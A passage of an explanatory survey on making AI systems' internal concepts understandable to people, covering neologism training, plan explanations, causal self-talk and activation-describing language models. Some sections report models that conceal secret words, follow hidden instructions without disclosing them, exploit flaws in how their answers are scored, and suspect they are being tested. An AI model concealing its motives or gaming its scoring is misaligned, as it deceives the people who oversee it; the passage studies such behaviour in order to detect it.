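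These replies give good reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts, but they don't show that words are the best way to teach them. Hewitt and colleagues cite the chess study as a success, but in that study Schut and colleagues deliberately avoided the need for new language by relying on the players' ability to generalise from examples. A word for a concept would help grandmasters discuss it only after they had learned it.

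### Asking a model what a new word means

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to give a language model new words. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new embedding to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and kept the rest of the model fixed, so it behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

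To give the new word a meaning, the researchers collected questions followed by an instruction such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the word in the gap. They paired each question with one answer that had the intended quality, such as flattery or brevity, and one that did not. They then adjusted only the numbers in the word's embedding until the word made answers with that quality more likely. They used 2,100 training examples for each word.

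They then asked the model what the word meant, which they call self-verbalisation. Sometimes they asked for synonyms, and they also asked 12 open questions and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into a description. They had not given the model a definition of the word, but it described a word trained on incorrect answers as a "lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

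A description can sound right and still be made up, so they replaced the new word with the description and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that the description closes:

score = (result − ordinary answers) / (training examples − ordinary answers)

In one experiment, a model was trained on a new word for "single-sentence" answers. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, while ordinary answers averaged 42.9. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the new word, one suggestion was "lack". Asking the model for a "lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences. That is a drop of 27.1 sentences, or 65% of the 41.7-sentence gap between ordinary answers and the training examples.

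The main tests covered seven qualities:

| Intended quality | New word | Full description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

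The new words worked well for most of the qualities, and the full descriptions often did nearly as well. New words also worked for four of the five more complex qualities, such as using island-related vocabulary. The method is therefore a promising way to control a model, and the descriptions clearly contain information about what the words do.

But a description that has the right effect on the model can still mislead a person. For example, "lack" made Gemini-2.5-Flash briefer too, cutting its median answer from 37 sentences to 4, but few people would expect a "lack answer" to be short. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They look like ordinary English, so people may not realise that there is anything to learn, which makes these words more likely to mislead than a buzz or a numbered token.

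The description with the highest score has a similar problem. It was meant to produce wrong answers, and was an instruction to be either enthusiastic and confused or brief and unhelpful, with a suggestion to reply with random characters. It scored 127%, higher than the training examples. But a person who read it would expect gibberish, and might not recognise a fluent answer containing a false fact as the same quality. The test only measures how a description changes the model's behaviour, so it doesn't check what people would expect after reading it.

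The researchers also chose nearly all of these qualities themselves, and people already have words for them. People can therefore check the model's descriptions, but this doesn't test whether they can learn an unfamiliar machine concept. One quality was closer to such a concept. An answer had this quality if a Gemini model assigned it a higher probability than it assigned a reference answer. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% when it saw a few examples instead. People could use the word to request these answers and still not know what the answers have in common.

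In an earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture a model's own standard of quality. They trained a new word on answers to which an earlier Gemma model had given high and low marks. When they asked for an extremely "good" answer in this new sense, the model gave its own replies an average of 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, the average was 3.2, and the model refused a request for a tiramisu recipe. Oddly, the model often gave refusals its lowest marks. The researchers discovered this by looking at the answers, as they would have had to do with any other unfamiliar word.

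### How much people can learn

A network can learn a new word from 2,100 examples without human effort, but a person who wants to understand it has far less time. The grandmasters needed only a dozen or so examples because they had spent most of their lives studying chess, which is partly why Schut and colleagues chose them. A new user of a robot has no such background, and 20 rounds with nine tokens did not clearly improve teams' scores.

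The number of concepts is another difficulty. Schut and colleagues roughly estimated how many concepts a layer contains by counting the independent directions in its activations. They found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. Even the difference of 412 is about a hundred times the number of concepts each grandmaster studied. The map of tokens suggests that a code with a regular structure is easier to learn, but a network's concepts may not have one.

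Someone therefore has to select what people learn. Teachable, widely useful concepts are a sensible choice, but they may not be the ones that matter most to a given decision. A concept that fails the teachability filter may still determine AlphaZero's next move, and an explanation built only from concepts that passed would omit it.

People may also learn a different concept from the one the machine uses, without either side's behaviour revealing the difference. Two chess players can likewise agree for years about what counts as a "weak pawn" until they disagree about an unusual position. They can then talk it over and settle on a meaning. With a network, researchers have to search for such a position deliberately, and they may have to start again if they retrain the network during the search.

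## Translating internal signals into human concepts and sentences

Engineers can make a machine express itself in human concepts, so that people don't have to be taught the machine's own. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that every AI system that works with people needs this ability, however it works internally.

### The case for symbols

An AI system might reason better with symbols, and people might need symbols to deal with the system. Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether symbols improve the system's reasoning, but argue that people's need for them is a reason to provide them either way.

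Kambhampati and colleagues argue for shared symbols by ruling out the alternatives. One is for people to learn the machine's internal representations, which they consider "a rather poor way for us to design our future". The other is for people and machines to exchange raw data, such as images, videos and movements. Raw data can work for tacit skills, which people have but can't easily describe. It is cumbersome for rules and preferences, because whoever receives it has to work out which part matters. Someone who wants a robot to keep off wet floors can say so in a sentence, but without words might have to compare many videos of the robot to convey the same preference. Kambhampati and colleagues believe this would take intolerable mental effort in complex tasks, and that the same problem may be why humans evolved language.

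The symbols must also be ones that people already understand. A system may form its own abstractions to save computation, but there is little reason to expect them to match human concepts. So the numbered tokens that agents developed to find a lost child would not qualify.

People need symbols to give advice as well as to receive explanations, since a buzzer on the shoulder can't carry anything back to the machine. In EXPAND, a project from the same research group, a person indicates which objects matter to an action. Software then finds those objects in the image and marks the area for an agent that learns from pixels, so the agent benefits from the advice without using the objects' names.

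Like Kearney and colleagues, Kambhampati and colleagues accept that an agent can learn and decide using signals that nobody has named, and that it can show people some of them directly. But they deny that showing the signals is enough. Their paper predates the 2022 article, so it is not a reply to it, and it reports no experiment on how much effort people need to interpret raw signals. The results from buzzers and charts suggest that whether raw signals are enough depends on the task. People coped with a single buzz before a wall, but felt rushed when given 24 reward bars with saliency maps. The case for symbols is therefore strongest for tasks with many steps and many possible reasons, which are also the tasks where people most need explanations.

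### Answering "why not my plan?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that explains an agent's plans in the users' own vocabulary. Users first list the concepts they consider relevant to the task. For each concept, the researchers collect situations where it is true and others where it is false, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's input can be either the game state or the agent's activations.

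The user then asks why the agent did not follow a different plan. The system tries that plan on the agent's model of the task. If the plan fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, something that has to be true for an action to work. If the plan succeeds but scores worse than the agent's plan, the system looks for what lowers its score.

One example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20. If the user asks why it doesn't walk left instead, the answer is that it can move left only when there is no skull on the left. In a modified version of the game, if the user asks why the agent doesn't attack the skull, the answer is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

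The search for a precondition is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a cleaning robot takes the long way to the kitchen, and its owner asks why it didn't drive over the metal strip in the doorway. The owner's vocabulary has five concepts: door open, bin empty, brush raised, light on, and battery above half. The system simulates the owner's plan, and the simulated robot gets stuck on the strip. The door was open and the bin was empty at that moment, so neither was the missing precondition. The other three concepts were false, so each is a candidate.

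The system then simulates the crossing from similar situations and looks at the cases where it works:

| Successful crossing | Brush raised | Light on | Battery above half | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | Brush, light |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | Brush |

A precondition must be true every time the action works, so the first crossing rules out the battery and the second rules out the light. Only the brush is left, so the system can now give the explanation that the robot couldn't cross because its brush wasn't raised. If a later simulation showed the robot crossing with its brush lowered, no candidates would be left, and the system would report that its vocabulary lacks the necessary concept, which might be the robot's speed.

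Classifiers make mistakes, and a few simulations can mislead, so the system also calculates how probable its explanation is. Suppose the classifiers are perfect and the system starts with even odds that a concept is a precondition. If the concept is true in half of all situations and in all ten successful crossings, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If it is true in 99% of situations, the same ten crossings raise the odds to only 1/0.99¹⁰, or about 1.1 to 1, because the concept would probably have been true anyway. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system gave one correct explanation a probability of only 51% because the concept was so common. It still chose that explanation because it had eliminated all the others.

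These answers describe the agent's model of the task, but they may not describe how the agent reached its decision. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent plans soundly with its model, but the cleaning robot may never have considered the doorway. The answer about the brush correctly explains why the owner's plan would have failed, even if no calculation about the brush led the robot to choose the hallway.

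The system also gives only one missing precondition, because people tend to prefer selective explanations. If crossing the strip required both a raised brush and a higher speed, the owner, told only about the brush, could raise it and see the robot get stuck again.

### What the user study measured

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested whether people wanted these explanations. Graduate students compared them with shorter ones that only identified the failed action or listed the cost of each step. The students preferred the explanation that named the missing precondition in 19 of 20 responses, and the one that named the source of the cost in 16 of 20. On average, they rated the completeness of the chosen explanations 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5, respectively.

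A second experiment measured performance. Students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the box would not move until the player turned on a switch, but nobody told the students this. Whenever they tried to push too early, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group saw a sentence naming the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map that highlighted an area including the switch.

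| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 s | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 s | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps), which supports the claim that words can save people effort. But the sentence told participants the rule they needed, while the map showed only where an AI agent would supposedly focus. The comparison might have been fairer with a circle around the switch and a note that it mattered. The students were also learning the rules of a game and didn't have to predict any agent's decisions, so the result doesn't show that they understood an agent better.

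People also have to supply the concepts used in the explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues asked 13 students who had played Sokoban to describe concepts relevant to two versions of the game. They received 25 different concepts for one version and 38 for the other, and trained classifiers for 18 and 32 of them, respectively. Collecting that many is manageable for a puzzle on a small grid, but a household robot would need far more concepts.

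### Reports the agent has to rely on

Many translation methods use a decoder, which is a network trained to read some property from another network's activations. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) points out that a decoder shows only that information is present, and the agent may never use it. Suppose a cleaning robot's activations include the colour of the walls. A decoder could learn to report "blue walls" almost perfectly, which would pass the tracking test. But the report would fail the influence test if the robot would take the same route past red walls.

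Feeding the decoder's report back to the agent as an extra input may not solve the problem, because the agent can learn to ignore it. The decoder draws its information from the agent's memory, so the report tells the agent nothing new.

Roy and colleagues solve this by making the agent forget. At some moments during training, they replace its memory with its memory from earlier in the same episode but let it keep the latest report. The agent then needs the report to find out what has happened since, much as someone with memory loss relies on notes. The researchers tried training it towards three different goals after the memory change:

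- Reward: earn as much as possible.
- Imitation: act as it would have done with its memory intact.
- Reconstruction: restore the memory it lost.

They tested the method in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing an identical duck. Each duck had one of four made-up names, such as "gavagai" or "dax". The agent had to collect the duck with a given name, but it could learn a duck's name only by entering its room and looking. It then returned to the centre and received a new instruction. The ducks usually kept their names, so the agent had to remember where each one was. But there was a 10% chance that the names would be shuffled, so it also had to notice when its memory was out of date.

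The agent reported which room it believed each duck was in. To test whether it relied on these reports, Roy and colleagues inserted a false one naming a random room and recorded where the agent went next. Agents with an ordinary decoder ignored it because nothing connected the report to their behaviour. Feeding the report back to the agent made only a tiny difference. With all three kinds of self-talk training, agents were much more likely to go to the room in the false report.

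Ordinary decoders looked just as good until the researchers intervened. Agents with ordinary decoders went to the room where they reported a duck about as consistently as agents trained in self-talk did. Someone who only watched the agents and read their reports could not have told which reports affected the agents' behavior.

The results were weaker when the agent reported the location of one duck in a short sentence instead of listing all four. Training for reward still worked best, and imitation had a moderate effect. Training to restore the memory either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make the agent rely on the report.

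But each time the researchers inserted a false report, they also reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode. The effect of the false reports therefore shows that the agent can act on its report when it has no memory of the episode, but not that the report guides it when its memory is intact. Roy and colleagues say that more complex tasks will require agents to combine an inserted report with what they already remember.

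Self-talk also has to be part of training, so it can't explain an existing agent without changing it. The reports covered only the agent's beliefs about the ducks, not its goals or plans, which an answer to "why did you do that?" might also need.

### Language models that describe activations

These systems have a fixed vocabulary, whereas a language model can produce any sentence. People can't get the same information by asking a model to write out its reasoning, because that text may not match the computation behind its answer. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations directly. A target model processes some text, and a second model, the describer, receives the resulting activations and describes their content in words. The describer is often a modified copy of the target.

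LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns this into a question-answering task. Its training has four steps:

1. A commercial language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions about the resulting behaviour and their answers.
2. The target processes a conversation that follows the instruction.
3. Software copies the target's activations from one layer into the describer, next to a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
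4. Training adjusts the describer until it gives the right answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists doubts about how well this generalises as a limitation of the method. Asking about an instruction to talk like a pirate is easy because a person or a model wrote it down, but the most interesting contents of an activation are those nobody specified.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make describers more general by training them on about a million varied examples. The describers were trained to answer the LatentQA questions, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and to predict the text before or after the activations they received. Researchers can produce unlimited examples of the last task from any collection of text, without writing answers.

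Activations from different sources can differ greatly in size, so the researchers rescale each one before adding it to the describer's own activation:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

v is the target's activation, h is the describer's activation, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), the formula shrinks it to the same length, (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9).

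In one of the hardest tests, the researchers used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, a model followed hidden instructions in an encoded part of its prompt, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

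### Checking a description by reversing it

Both methods require the right answers, or at least the surrounding text, to train the describer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They train two models together. The describer receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The second model, the reconstructor, uses only that text to estimate the activation. Training rewards the describer when the estimate is close to the original.

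They measure success as the share of variation that the text preserves:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 4, and the recreated ones have an average squared error of 1, the score is 0.75. Before this training, the describer learned to summarize the preceding text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The final systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

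The two models could develop a private code that scores well but makes no sense to people. In some early experiments without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up. In the final systems, rearranging the text, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can also edit the description to test whether what it describes affects the model's output. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began with a man grabbing a carrot, and the description suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced words related to rabbits with words related to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, although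 some of the new endings were odd.

A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not include the answer it was meant to produce. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but hidden instructions said that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and again used the difference to alter the activation. This made the model give odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than a random change to the activation did.

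Descriptions have also led researchers to causes they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal signals mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

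But the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring activations were more likely to be true. These checks apply only to claims about the text, which anyone can read, so a claim such as "the model suspects a test" is harder to check.

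Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested that claim indirectly. They expected a model to suspect a test less often when prompts looked realistic, so they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. In all 11, the descriptions then mentioned a suspected test as often as before or less often. This suggests the descriptions track something related to suspicion, but it doesn't show how strongly the model suspected a test in any one case.

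### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A describer is itself a language model that has learned many facts in training. If a target has just processed "United States" and the describer answers that the currency is the dollar, that fact could have come from either model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran several experiments to test which model such answers come from.

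First, they gave a language model the original text and question without any activations. On six sets of factual questions, one model averaged 64%, the same as a LatentQA describer with access to the activations. A second model averaged 68%, compared with 61% for its describer. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a describer has learned anything about the target beyond the text it read.

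Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and answered the questions from that reconstruction. On most question sets, this worked about as well as LatentQA. A describer could therefore succeed by working out what the target had read and then using its own knowledge to answer.

The researchers then invented people and trained a target on facts about them, such as their country and favourite food. When the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with the names, the describer identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it apparently based them on the names. With made-up names and made-up facts, it scored zero.

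They also ran the reverse test, teaching the made-up facts to the describer but not to the target. A describer that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero, but this one answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses. Even those guesses had to come from the describer, because the target had never been taught about the made-up countries and foods.

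Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, using shuffled facts. They trained their oracles before the target learned the facts, so the oracles could not have learned them in their own training. For three openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% without this training to about 14% with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The secret words are similar evidence, because they did not appear in the text the targets were processing.

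These results show that descriptions can contain information from the target that isn't in the text, but they don't establish that a given sentence does. At 14% accuracy, most answers are wrong. A later paper, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), still lists reconstruction of the surrounding text as one reason these systems are hard to evaluate. It recommends improving the training conversations and giving the describer activations from several layers at once.

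Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer, because their describer receives one activation and no question that might suggest what to say, and its text is too short to copy a long input. When they trained their describers to answer questions instead, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the describers produced confident but made-up answers.

Their describer starts as a copy of the target, however, so the two share knowledge. One test used a model that had read fictional research about flaws in how developers score AI answers, and had learned to exploit those flaws. Its describer sometimes correctly named the fictional study, which helped an automated investigator discover why the model behaved as it did. But the describer's own weights already contained the study, so naming it is weak evidence that the activation contained it. This may not matter to an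 investigator who wants to know what a model has learned, but someone who wants to know what caused a particular answer would need an experiment like the one with rewards and penalties.

AXIS, a method presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, explains an agent's behavior using simulated counterfactuals instead of reading its activations. A language model queries a simulator to find out what would have happened if, for instance, another car had not been there, and then writes an explanation from the results. If a self-driving car stopped but would have kept going without the other car, the model can correctly write that the other car made it stop. This tests what influenced the behavior without needing access to the network. But it can't reveal which internal signal was responsible, and the explanations are only as accurate as the simulator.

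### What a sentence leaves out

Even a description with a high reconstruction score can omit the part of an activation that matters most. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, one spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the other from −1 to 1. A description that gave the first number exactly and left out the second would capture 99% of the variance. But if the agent turned left or right depending on the second number, the description would not explain why it turned. A description that scored 0.6 to 0.8 could leave out much more.

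A describer's output also depends on which layer of the network it was trained on. For the model that exploited flaws in scoring, descriptions from a describer trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned the general idea behind the behaviour. Those from describers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits that the scoring favoured, but not the idea that connected them.

Translation into a user's own concepts loses information in a way that is easier to see. When Sreedharan and colleagues' system explains why a plan is too expensive, it states the lowest cost it has found for an action when certain concepts are true. Imagine that the cleaning robot's usual route costs 20 units of battery. Its owner suggests a shortcut with 12 units of ordinary driving and one rug to cross. In simulations, crossing the rug costs 10 units when it is dry and 45 when it is soaked:

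| | Monday, dry rug | Tuesday, soaked rug |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the usual route | 20 | 20 |
| Actual cost of the shortcut | 12 + 10 = 22 | 12 + 45 = 57 |
| Explanation | "Crossing the rug costs at least 10" | "Crossing the rug costs at least 10" |

The sentence is true on both days and is enough to show that the shortcut costs more than 20. Adding "wet" to the vocabulary might not change the sentence, because the search starts with one concept per step and stops as soon as it can show that the shortcut is worse. If driving over wet tiles adds almost nothing to the cost, "rug" is the best single concept on both days.

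Suppose the owner moves a chair, which reduces the ordinary driving on the shortcut from 12 units to 7. The shortcut's total would fall from 22 to 17 units on Monday, so the robot should take it, and from 57 to 52 on Tuesday, so the robot should still avoid it. An owner who had heard only the sentence would expect the same decision on both days, while one who had seen the original totals would know that moving the chair could help only on Monday.
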